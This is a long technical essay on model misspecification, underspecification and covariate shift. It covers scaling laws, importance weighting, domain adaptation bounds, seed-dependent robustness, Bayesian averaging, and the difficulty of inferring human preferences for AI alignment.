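Ge and colleagues argue that modern models are so expressive that almost every possible true distribution nearly falls within the family. Gogolashvili and colleagues make a similar argument about *overparameterized* models, which have more parameters than training examples. They say extra parameters improve the approximation and bring the misspecified case close to the well-specified one. This would explain why such models seem to cope better with covariate shift.

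The universal approximation theorem supports this argument because its error bound holds at every input in the region. The amplified error of order $C\varepsilon^2$ that Amortila and colleagues warn of therefore shrinks as the network grows. With a density ratio of $C=100$, reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers this error from about 0.01 to about 0.0001.

Language models also don't have to assume a particular shape for the noise, because they give a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or piece of a word). Grünwald and van Ommen's regression models went wrong because they made such an assumption.

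However, neither group measured how close any real network comes to the truth. The argument holds only if some network has a small error wherever test inputs may fall and training finds such a network.

### Random features under covariate shift

*Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, 2021) derives exact errors for a simplified network. The hidden units' weights are random and fixed, and ridge regression fits only the output weights. The inputs are Gaussian, with different covariances in training and testing. The true function is linear with a random direction, and the training outputs contain noise. The numbers of examples, inputs and hidden units all go to infinity in fixed proportions.

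A shift counts as harder if the test inputs vary relatively more in directions where the training inputs varied little, and their overall variance is at least as large as in training. Tripuraneni and colleagues prove that, when the overall variance is the same in training and testing, adding hidden units never increases the *bias*, the part of the error that remains after averaging over training samples and random weights. In the overparameterized range, with regularization close to zero, extra units also never increase the rest of the error or the gap between the errors under a harder and an easier shift.

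The gap remains, though. Suppose there are twice as many training examples as input dimensions, the noise has variance 0.1, and the true function has variance 1 on the training inputs. From training to test, the variance falls from 2 to 1/3 in a third of the input directions and rises from 1/2 to 4/3 in the others. With infinitely many hidden units and the best possible regularization, the formula of Tripuraneni and colleagues gives a mean squared error of 0.08 without the shift and 0.14 with it.

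Ordinary linear regression on the original inputs would have errors of 0.10 and 0.18. The random-feature model has lower error because of regularization, since with infinitely many units it has the same error as ridge regression on the original inputs. It can't be approximating the true function better, because the linear family already contains that function.

Assuming a linear truth is less restrictive than it sounds, because the model can learn only linear functions in this limit, and many nonlinear truths lead to the same behaviour. But this limit also means the theory can't show whether a large network approximates a complicated function well enough to withstand a shift. A real network also trains its hidden units, and real inputs are rarely Gaussian. Many shifts can't be ranked by difficulty under this definition, because they help in some directions and hurt in others.

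Tripuraneni and colleagues find that, with infinitely many hidden units and equal overall variance, the best regularization strength doesn't depend on the shift. This differs from the theory of kernel ridge regression, where Ma and colleagues recommend less regularization as the density ratio grows. Ma and colleagues protect against the worst true function in the family, whereas Tripuraneni and colleagues average over random true functions.

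### Scaling laws as a measure of the gap

*Scaling laws* are formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and its amount of training data. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models and fitted

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens and $L$ is the average log loss per token. The second term is the shortfall from finite model size and the third is the shortfall from finite data, so they roughly correspond to approximation error and estimation error. Imperfect optimization can contribute to both. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data.

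*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the data from the published plots and found that this formula fitted them badly. (Chinchilla is the largest model from the 2022 work.) The original optimizer had stopped too early, and rounding the constants had biased the predictions. The reported confidence intervals in the 2022 work were also implausibly narrow, since intervals of that width would have required over 600,000 experiments.

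The last two columns below apply both sets of constants to a model the size of Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens.

| Fit | $E$ | $A$ | $\alpha$ | $B$ | $\beta$ | Shortfall from size | Shortfall from data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 | 0.083 | 0.163 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482.0 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 | 0.081 | 0.075 |

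The shortfall from limited size is small and barely differs between the fits. If $E$ is the randomness of the text itself, a shortfall of 0.081 means that limited size typically lowers the probability the model gives the actual next token by about 8 percent. With the corrected constants, halving this shortfall takes about 7 times as many parameters, and reducing it to a tenth takes about 750 times as many, or 52 trillion.

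Whether 0.081 counts as "approximately" well-specified depends on the use. Over a text of 1,000 tokens, the small differences multiply, making a typical text about $10^{35}$ times less probable than it should be. That may hardly matter to someone who wants a good guess at the next word.

$E$ may also contain approximation error. If networks of this type had some error that no increase in size could remove, the formula would include it in $E$, because the fit cannot separate it from the randomness of the text. The correction moved $E$ by 0.13, more than the whole shortfall from size.

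More importantly for covariate shift, the losses are averages over text from the training distribution. A shortfall of 0.081 could be spread evenly over all text, or it could come entirely from 1 percent of the text, with a shortfall of 8.1 per token there and none elsewhere. The scaling law would be the same in both cases. But if the test consisted only of that 1 percent, the density ratio would be 100, and misspecification amplification would typically make the model's probability for the actual next token more than 3,000 times too low.

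Later work has supported Hoffmann and colleagues' practical advice more than any particular set of constants. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that their guidance on dividing computation between model size and data holds up under various changes to the analysis, but that guidance doesn't depend on the value of $E$. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, concluded that differences in the formula, the training setup and the fitting method can significantly change the conclusions.

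Even the form of the law is unsettled. *Skaling* (2026) proposes an alternative in which model size and data interact, so the losses from limited size and limited data are no longer just added together. On one large collection of training runs, the usual formula had an $R^2$ (the share of variation it explains) of 0.995 and the alternative had 0.998. When the formulas were extrapolated to larger models, the usual one's error was about three times the alternative's, although a variant of the usual formula did better in the farthest extrapolation. Two formulas can therefore fit the observed losses almost equally well and still give different estimates of how much of the loss comes from limited size.

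### Importance weights that wear off

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that reweighting the training data loses its effect in deep networks. This can also be a sign that the model family is correct, but in their case it has a different cause.

Researchers trained networks to distinguish 5,000 pictures of cats from 5,000 pictures of dogs, using weights from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs. The weights strongly influenced the networks early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear relation to the share of test pictures labelled as dogs. Models trained with different weights, each a majority vote of nine training runs, agreed on the label of a test picture 82 percent of the time on average. Single runs with the same weights but different random starting points agreed 78 percent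 of the time.

The same thing happened when Byrd and Lipton trained BERT, a language model, to recognize paraphrases, though it took over 100 passes through the training data instead of the usual three or four. L2 regularization, which penalizes large network weights, restored some of the effect. So did batch normalization, which rescales values inside the network. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. Removing examples of one class from the training set changed the predictions, even though weighting the loss did not.

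The explanation starts with *separable* data, on which some member of the family classifies every training example correctly. Suppose the input is a single number, the nearest cat lies at $-1$ and the nearest dog at $+1$, and the classifier answers "dog" above a boundary $b$. Its score is $R(x-b)$, where $R$ measures its confidence. For high scores the usual log loss decays exponentially, so if dogs have weight $w$, the total loss is approximately

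$$w\,e^{-R(1-b)}+e^{-R(1+b)},$$

which is smallest at $b=-\log w/(2R)$. With $w=256$ and $R=10$, the boundary lies at $-0.28$, so the weight has moved it towards the cats. But once the classifier separates the data, training can always lower the loss further by increasing $R$. At $R=100$ the boundary is at $-0.028$, and it keeps moving towards 0, halfway between the nearest cat and the nearest dog.

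Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved the general result that, for linear classifiers on separable data, gradient descent approaches the boundary with the largest *margin*, the distance to the nearest training examples, whatever weights the examples have. The bound on the remaining difference shrinks like $1/\log t$ after $t$ steps, so halving the bound can take a million steps instead of a thousand. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explain the result more simply. Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and copies of a point don't change which boundary has the largest margin.

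Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended the result to regression with squared loss. In a linear model with more parameters than examples, each training step adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters. If the training inputs are linearly independent, only one setting of the parameters reachable by such steps fits all the examples exactly. Training therefore reaches the same solution by a different path when the examples are reweighted.

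Zhai and colleagues prove that weighting the training examples barely changes what a very wide network learns, even when the weights change during training, as in the game against an adversary that Wen and colleagues used. Weak regularization doesn't help, because a network that still fits the training data almost perfectly ends up close to the one trained without weights. The proofs assume networks so wide that they behave almost like linear models, and training without early stopping.

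### Why the lost effect is no evidence of a correct family

A straight line fitted to just two recorded cars behaves the same way. Suppose one car travelled at 20 km/h and stopped in 10 metres, the other travelled at 60 km/h and stopped in 54 metres, and both distances equal the true averages. With $s$ again the speed in tens of kilometres per hour, least squares gives the line $11s-12$ for any positive weights on the two cars, because this line fits both exactly. Reweighting only these two cars therefore cannot reveal that the family of lines is still misspecified, even though the line predicts 120 metres at 120 km/h instead of 180.

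Byrd and Lipton considered the objection that the weights might have little effect on their networks simply because the model family was correct. When they changed the labels of 5 percent of the training pictures in each class, the weights still had little effect. If the networks had learned the true probabilities, large weights should have mattered. After this change, a picture of a cat has the label "dog" one time in twenty, so any weight above 19 to 1 in favour of dogs makes "dog" the better answer for every picture. Instead of learning the true probabilities, the networks had fitted every label, including the wrong ones.

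The weights in these experiments depended on the class, not the input. Under covariate shift, the weights would also have no effect on a correct family that has converged to the truth, so the lack of an effect can't distinguish a correct family from one that fits every training example.

Wang and colleagues show that losing the effect of the weights can be harmful. In their example, the two classes form separate clusters and are equally common in the test data but very unequal in the training data. When the imbalance is severe enough, the boundary with the largest margin has a test error of at least 1/8. Yet the same family contains a linear classifier whose error approaches zero as the problem grows, and training with suitable weights can find it if the loss doesn't decay exponentially.

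Their remedy is a loss that falls like $1/z$ for high scores $z$. In the example with the nearest cat at $-1$ and the nearest dog at $+1$, a weight of 256 then puts the boundary at about $-0.88$ however large $R$ becomes. In experiments with image classifiers, this loss improved test accuracy by up to 9 percent over the usual loss with weights. In their theory, weights equal to the cube of the usual ones work better, so the density ratio isn't the right choice even when the weights have an effect again. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) still describes regularization and batch normalization as only partial remedies.

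These results mostly concern networks that fit their training data completely, which large language models don't do in their main phase of training. The same text can continue in many ways, so even a perfect model would have a loss well above zero. Xu and colleagues proved that, for linear classifiers, weights still affect the solution on the part of the data that isn't separable. The proportions of different kinds of text in the training data also act as weights, and by this reasoning should keep influencing a language model however long it trains.

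## If the family contains the truth, will training find it?

Training finds the truth only if the data distinguish it from the family's other members. A rich family usually contains many functions that fit the training data about as well as the truth does but disagree on new inputs. Enlarging a family can therefore replace misspecification with this problem, called *underspecification*. For example, a straight line fitted to a parabola on $[0,2]$ fails beyond 2 because no line has the right shape. A polynomial of degree 10 fitted to the same data can do far worse there, even though its family contains the parabola.

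### Polynomials of degree 2 and degree 10

Let the truth be $x^2$, and suppose the fitted polynomial is within 0.001 of it everywhere on $[0,2]$. The error is a polynomial of degree at most 2 in the family of quadratics and at most 10 in the larger family. *Chebyshev polynomials* give the exact limit on how fast such an error can grow outside $[0,2]$. The Chebyshev polynomial $T_k$ has degree $k$ and stays between −1 and 1 on $[-1,1]$. Outside that interval, no polynomial of the same or lower degree that stays within those bounds on $[-1,1]$ is larger in absolute value. The largest possible error at a point $x$ beyond 2 is therefore $0.001\,T_k(x-1)$, where $k$ is the family's maximum degree.

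| Degree $k$ | Largest error at $x=2.1$ | Largest error at $x=3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0014 | 0.007 |
| 4 | 0.0030 | 0.097 |
| 6 | 0.0072 | 1.35 |
| 10 | 0.042 | 262 |

The true value at $x=3$ is 9, so the degree-10 polynomial could predict anything from −253 to 271.

More data would eventually identify the true polynomial, because two different polynomials of degree 10 agree at no more than ten points. But with noisy outcomes and inputs spread evenly over $[0,2]$, least squares needs about 1.3 billion times as many examples in the degree-10 family as in the quadratic one to predict the value at $x=3$ equally well. The guarantee of Ge and colleagues for correct families covers both cases, despite this difference in how much data they need.

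In the family of all continuous functions, no amount of data from $[0,2]$ is enough to identify the true function. One member equals $x^2$ up to 2 and stays at 4 after that. Another equals $x^2$ up to 2 and then drops back to zero. Both have the same training loss as the truth on every dataset from $[0,2]$.

Small families can have the same problem. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) simulates an epidemic with a standard model and then fits the same model to the early case counts, so the family contains the truth by construction. The model has two parameters, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average number of days $D$ a person stays infectious. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta-1/D$, so the early counts determine only that difference.

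Infections grow by about 5 percent a day with a transmission rate of $\beta=0.55$ and an infectious period of $D=2$ days, or with $\beta=0.10$ and $D=20$. But in a population of a million, the first epidemic peaks at about 4,300 simultaneous infections and the second at about 153,000. D'Amour and colleagues got different forecasts depending on the value of $D$ at which they started the fitting procedure. Epidemiologists use other evidence, such as studies of how the virus behaves in patients, to help estimate $D$.

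### A bound with both problems in it

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an inequality in which misspecification and underspecification appear as separate terms. It concerns classifiers that answer 0 or 1. Let $\varepsilon_S(h)$ be the share of training-distribution inputs that classifier $h$ gets wrong, and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ the share of test-distribution inputs. Then every $h$ in the family $\mathcal H$ satisfies

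$$\varepsilon_T(h)\ \le\ \varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(S,T)+\lambda.$$

The first term is the ordinary error, which we can measure on held-out training data. The last term, $\lambda$, is the *best joint error*, the smallest $\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_T(h)$ that any single member achieves. If it is large, no member does well on both distributions, so we can't expect training on one to produce a good classifier for the other.

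The middle term is a *divergence* between the two input distributions, as far as the family can detect it:

$$\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(S,T)=\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal H}\Big|\Pr_{x\sim S}[h(x)\ne h'(x)]-\Pr_{x\sim T}[h(x)\ne h'(x)]\Big|.$$

This term measures how much the rate of disagreement between two members of the family can change from training to test. If two members agree on 99 percent of training inputs but only 40 percent of test inputs, the term is at least 0.59.

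To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the member with the lowest joint error. On the test inputs, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. The test disagreement exceeds the training disagreement by at most the divergence term, and the training disagreement is at most $\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_S(h^*)$. Adding these terms gives the bound.

A larger family can only lower $\lambda$, because it has more candidates for $h^*$, and can only raise the divergence, because it has more pairs of classifiers that might disagree. Both effects appear in the earlier example, where the hundredth decimal digit of the input makes the label 1 for every training input and 0 for every test input. For classifiers that output 1 above some threshold, the divergence is practically zero, since no threshold can separate the two sets of inputs, but $\lambda$ is 1. For the family of all functions,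 $\lambda$ is zero and the divergence is 1. Either way, the bound for the rule "always output 1" comes to 1, which is its actual test error.

Estimating the divergence requires only unlabelled inputs. Ben-David and colleagues train a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs, and the better it does, the larger the estimated divergence. With finite samples, the bound gains another term that grows with the richness of the family, as *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out in comparing linear with nonlinear classifiers. The best joint error, $\lambda$, is harder to estimate because it depends on test labels. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) says that $\lambda$ is usually intractable to compute and that the bound is often very loose, because $\lambda$ includes errors from both distributions. So the inequality explains the trade-off,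 but a practitioner can't use it to choose the size of the family.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) proved that any method without labelled test examples needs both conditions. Even under covariate shift, neither a small best joint error nor similar input distributions is enough on its own. They also found pairs of tasks that look identical in the available data, where importance weighting greatly improves learning in one task and badly damages it in the other.

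Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, considered a small family that contains the true rule for the test task. Even with strong assumptions about how the training and test distributions are related, the number of examples needed grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. Most of these examples can be unlabelled test inputs, which are often easy to collect.

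### What breaks the tie

*No-free-lunch* theorems make no assumptions about the true function. Suppose there are 100 possible inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, and the learner has seen the labels of 80. The other 20 have $2^{20}$ possible labellings, about a million, all consistent with the data. Averaged over those labellings, every method gets exactly half of the 20 right, because each unseen input is labelled 0 in half of the labellings and 1 in the other half.

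This means that any success on unseen inputs rests on an assumption about which functions are plausible. It is not an argument against learning, because nobody believes that all labellings are equally likely. A training method treats some functions as more plausible than others whenever it picks one of several members that fit equally well, and its preferences are usually called its *inductive bias*.

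A good inductive bias can help training find the true function, $x^2$, among the degree-10 polynomials. The rival $x^2+0.001\,T_{10}(x-1)$ is off by 262 at $x=3$. When both are expanded in powers of $x$, the absolute values of the coefficients sum to 1 for $x^2$ and about 263 for the rival, so a mild penalty on that sum makes training choose $x^2$.

But the result depends on how the learner writes the polynomials. If it instead builds its functions from $T_0(x-1)$ up to $T_{10}(x-1)$, the same sums are 4 and 4.001, and the penalty hardly distinguishes the two functions, even though the family, the data and the type of penalty are unchanged. Similarly, the functions favoured by a penalty on a neural network's weights depend on how the architecture turns weights into functions.

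Inductive bias always picks some answer beyond the data, and that answer is right if the bias happens to match the truth. But the bias gives no evidence that it does. Testing on held-out inputs from $[0,2]$ can't show this either, because the chosen function will be accurate there whether it continues as the parabola or turns flat at 2. This holds for any bias, including a preference for short programs.

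### Networks that differ only in their random seed

D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification in real systems by training the same network many times with different *random seeds*, the numbers that determine the initial weights and other random choices. They compared the trained networks on ordinary held-out data and on *stress tests*, which use altered or unusual inputs.

One experiment used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It also used 30 copies of a larger network, BiT, all fine-tuned from one checkpoint already trained on a much bigger collection. The stress tests included ImageNet photographs with artificial damage at the highest of five levels, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings.

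| Test images | ResNet-50, mean accuracy | Standard deviation | BiT, mean accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

Accuracy varied more than twenty times as much across the ResNet-50 copies on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Choosing the copy with the best accuracy on ordinary images would not have helped much, because that accuracy was at most weakly related to accuracy on the damaged images.

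Still, the seed explains only a small part of the failure. Average accuracy fell by 56 percentage points on pixelated images, and a lucky seed would recover only a few of those points. All 50 copies share most of the weakness, which could come from a shared inductive bias or from a family that contains no good solution. This experiment can't distinguish the two. D'Amour and colleagues describe their method as conservative, since changing the seed reaches only some of the members that fit equally well.

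"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" contrasts underspecification with *structural* failure. Its example of structural failure is a classifier for skin lesions that relied on the ink doctors had used to mark suspicious spots. The ink carried real information about the diagnosis, so the most accurate predictor for the training data has to use it, and retraining with another random seed would not have changed that. With underspecification, a predictor without the defect can be just as accurate on the training distribution.

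Their language experiments fit this second description. They trained BERT from scratch five times and fine-tuned each copy twenty times to rate how similar two sentences are. The networks' ratings had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. To test for gender stereotypes, they measured how much more similar each network rated "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" than to "a man is walking", for many professions. The correlation between these differences and the share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across networks. The strength of this correlation was only weakly related to accuracy on the main task, so a network doesn't need the stereotype to do the task well.

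Medical systems can be underspecified too. The performance of ten copies of a network that detects eye disease varied more on images from a camera model absent from the training data than on the standard test set, though the new camera supplied only 287 images. Linear families can also be underspecified. D'Amour and colleagues used British genetic data to build 1,000 linear predictors of eye pressure, each with different representatives of closely correlated genetic variants. All did about equally well on British test data, but their ranking there correlated only weakly (0.135) with their ranking on people outside the British group.

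### Averaging over every network that fits

If many networks fit the data, one could average their predictions, as Bayesian inference does. The average should at least be uncertain where the networks disagree. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, report that it can be less accurate than a single network. On heavily pixelated photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, a Bayesian average of networks was right 44 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for a single network with the most probable weights, which is roughly what standard training with a penalty on large weights finds. On undamaged photographs, the Bayesian average was more accurate by over 5 percentage points.

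In MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are black in every training image. Black is encoded as zero, so the weights on these pixels have no effect on the network's output during training. Their posterior distribution is therefore the same as the prior, and every network in the average has random weights there. Standard training shrinks these weights to zero, because only the penalty affects them. If noise brightens the corners of a test image, the output of the single network doesn't change, but each network in the average multiplies the noise by its random weights.

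Averaging over random weights doesn't cancel their effect in a neural network. Suppose a hidden unit with ReLU activation receives a total of 1 from the informative pixels, and a hundred corner pixels change from 0 to 1. If each corner weight comes from a bell curve with variance 1, the corners add a random amount with a standard deviation of 10. This raises the unit's average output from 1 to about 4.5, because ReLU cuts off the negative values. In a model that is linear in its weights, the average would still be 1, which is why Izmailov and colleagues find that Bayesian linear regression is mostly safe from this problem.

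Black pixels are one example of a problem that arises whenever some weighted sum of the inputs is constant throughout the training data, since the data then don't constrain the first layer's weights in that direction. Izmailov and colleagues confirmed this on MNIST by adding noise to the test images along the fifty directions that varied least in training. The single network was hardly affected, but the Bayesian average lost accuracy. Along the fifty directions that varied most, the two were similarly robust.

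Here the family contains at least one reasonable solution, the single network, but the posterior fails to concentrate in some directions. This differs from the Bayesian straight line, whose posterior concentrated on a wrong stopping distance even though the family lacked the truth.

Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior that keeps weights small in directions where the training inputs barely vary. This prior made the Bayesian networks much more robust on most tests, and often competitive with averages of separately trained networks, but the Bayesian average still did worse than a single network on images with altered contrast. Their experiments use small networks because accurate Bayesian inference takes an enormous amount of computation.

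The better prior and the standard penalty both amount to assuming that an input which never varied in training doesn't matter. That is correct for noise in the corner of an image, but it would be wrong for a warning light that never came on while the training data were collected.

### Quantities that nobody observes

In all these cases, labelled examples from the test distribution would reveal the error. That check isn't available when the aim is to learn something that never appears in the data, such as what a person wants. Steinhardt calls such a quantity a *latent variable* and considers models of the form

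$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_z p(y\mid z)\,p(z\mid x),$$

where $x$ might be the price and type of the drinks on offer, $y$ the drink that a customer buys, and $z$ the customer's preferences. One fits the model to purchases and then reads off $z$. If the family is wrong, good predictions of $y$ are no assurance that $z$ means what its label suggests.

Steinhardt gives the example of a customer who prefers cold drinks on warm days, in a dataset that doesn't record temperature. Suppose half the days are warm, and the customer buys a cold drink on 90 percent of warm days and 10 percent of cool ones. A model without the weather predicts a cold drink half the time, which is exactly right for a day picked at random. But the model also implies that the customer is indifferent between hot and cold drinks, which isn't true on any day. If something else in the records correlates with temperature, the model may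 attribute the preference to that instead.

As a remedy, Steinhardt suggests judging a model by its predictions in many different situations, including ones that could happen but haven't. A heatwave, for example, would expose the indifferent customer at once. He concedes that it is unclear how to train for this, since nobody has data from situations that did not occur.

A commenter on the essay objects that a system capable of learning human values would also have to be able to do scientific research. If it were fitting a line to data that obviously followed a parabola, it would try other curves, notice that a quadratic fits better, and continue until it had a family that appears to be well-specified. Another commenter blames limited data more than the family, because even with a correct family, the inferred latent variables can be wrong if there is too little data.

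The first objection is convincing for the parabola, where the misfit is visible, and probably for the drinks, since a competent researcher would think of the weather. It doesn't help when rival explanations predict exactly the same behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that this happens when we try to infer a person's preferences without knowing how rational they are.

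They describe a person by a *reward function* $R$, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a *planner* $p$, which turns a reward function into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour $\pi=p(R)$. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces $\pi$. For example, three different descriptions predict that someone will smoke every day. The person may enjoy smoking and act rationally, or want to stop but lack the willpower. Formally, they could even hate everything they do and be perfectly anti-rational, always choosing the action they value least.

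Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching for longer or in more situations can't help. This also limits Steinhardt's remedy, because the rival explanations agree in hypothetical situations too. Asking the smoker doesn't solve the problem either, since the answer is also behaviour, and someone has to decide whether to believe it.

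Preferring simple explanations is not enough to identify the right one, because reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged and barely lengthens the description. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with an informal argument, that the explanation most people would accept is much more complicated than the absurd ones.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the missing piece is a set of *normative assumptions* about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. These can't come from observing behaviour alone. People evidently share many of them, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions would be enough to infer the rest from data.

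A language model trained on human writing may pick up many of these shared judgements. In her talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024), who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, says she used to worry that a robot told to clean a room would sweep away a carefully built house of cards. Google's Gemini model can now infer that the owner probably wants to keep it. But developers train systems using a separate reward model, fitted to human feedback, instead of using that judgement directly. The reward model can be wrong even if the language model could have predicted people's objections. Dragan thinks asking the language model what people want is promising, but in her example, rewording a moral question changed the model's answer from no to yes.

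## How do large models fare when the inputs change?

Large models usually lose accuracy when the inputs change, and how much they lose depends more on their training data than on their architecture. The drop can come from approximation error, underspecification, or a change in the correct output for a given input. Under covariate shift, only approximation error is misspecification in the strict sense, and experiments on large models rarely isolate it.

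### The rebuilt ImageNet test set

By 2019, researchers had spent almost ten years improving image classifiers on the same ImageNet test images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether the reported accuracies would hold on new images. They took 10,000 photographs from a similar upload period on Flickr, the source of much of the original collection. They then hired online workers to verify the labels under the original instructions.

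Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points. A ResNet with 152 layers dropped from 78.3 to 67.0 percent, and AlexNet, an older network, from 56.5 to 44.0 percent.

Chance can't explain drops of this size, because with 10,000 images the random error is only about one point. Another possible cause was years of tuning to the old test images. In that case the newest models, which had gone through the most tuning, should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less. Across all models, the two accuracies in percent roughly follow the line

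$$\text{new}=1.11\times\text{old}-20.2,$$

so each point gained on the old images was worth slightly more than a point on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs are slightly harder. When they used only the easiest images from their pool of candidates, the original accuracies came back almost exactly.

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) point out in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* that people do about equally well on both test sets. So the correct label for a given photograph probably didn't change, and the drop comes from the classifiers. We can't tell from this experiment whether the classifiers' model families lack a better classifier or training failed to find one.

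### One line for thousands of models

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted their accuracy before and after many shifts. They rescaled both axes with the *probit* transform, which converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes 1 and 97.7 percent becomes 2. On this scale, 219 ImageNet models tested on the rebuilt images fell almost exactly on a straight line, with an $R^2$ of 0.996.

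On the small images of CIFAR-10, nearest-neighbour methods and kernel machines followed the same line as deep networks. Models moved along the line but not off it when their size, regularization or training time changed, or when they were trained on random subsets of 1 to 80 percent of the data.

Under these shifts, a richer family helps about as much as its accuracy on the original test set would predict. This doesn't explain why accuracy drops. If the new test set has more hard images, anything that helps with hard images, whether a richer family or more data, raises accuracy on both test sets.

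We also can't tell from the line whether the gap would eventually close. The formula of Recht and colleagues, which uses plain percentages, predicts that a model scoring 100 percent on the old images would score only 91 percent on the new ones. A rising straight line on the probit scale predicts that the same model would score 100 percent on the new images too. The line fits the measurements better on the probit scale, but both predictions are extrapolations.

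If training left the choice among classifiers open, models with equal accuracy before a shift could differ widely after it. They hardly differ on the rebuilt ImageNet, but they do on Camelyon17, a dataset of breast tissue images whose test images come from a hospital absent from the training data, with different staining and imaging. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95 percent accuracy on tissue from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50 percent (chance) to 95 percent at the new hospital. The spread remained after they averaged each model over ten training runs, though strong data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) reduced it. Some of these models did well on tissue from both the training hospitals and the new one, so the spread is a case of underspecification.

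Later work showed that the relation can even reverse. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) report in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels in the training data, together with irrelevant features, can be enough to make the models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse after a shift. They also prove a lower bound on the error of linear classifiers after the shift. A classifier can fit a wrong label by putting weight on irrelevant features, which adds little error until those features change. This failure too is mainly underspecification, because other models in the family ignore the irrelevant features.

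### Effective robustness

Because more accurate models also tend to be more accurate after a shift, a high score on shifted images doesn't show that a model handles shifts unusually well. *Effective robustness* corrects for this by measuring how far a model lies above the line. Let $\beta$ be the function fitted to ordinary ImageNet models that predicts accuracy after the shift from accuracy before it. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is

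$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{old}}(f)\big).$$

Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points on the rebuilt test set, so a model that scores 75 percent on the old images should score about 63 percent on the new ones. CLIP, a family of OpenAI models that learned to match 400 million web images with their captions, loses only about 6 points. A CLIP model that scores 75 percent on the old images would score about 69 percent on the new ones, which is 6 points higher than expected. This difference is called effective robustness.

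No earlier technique had achieved this on the rebuilt test set. CLIP differed from ordinary classifiers in several ways, so Fang and colleagues tested the possible causes separately. They could rule out the number of training images because earlier experiments had shown that training on a random subset lowers accuracy without changing effective robustness.

To test the role of language, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They then trained one network on the photographs with this text and another on the same photographs with ordinary class labels. Both networks fell on the same trend line, so training with text did not improve effective robustness. Starting from the language half of OpenAI's trained CLIP model raised accuracy but did not improve effective robustness either.

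CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with short texts such as "a photo of a duck", so the wording might matter too. In more than a hundred experiments with different wordings, some wordings raised effective robustness, but only as much as mixing in random guesses would. Random guessing is useless, but it lies above the line because it loses no accuracy under a shift. Training with the *contrastive* loss, which rewards a network for giving matching pairs similar representations, produced little or no effective robustness when the training images came from ImageNet.

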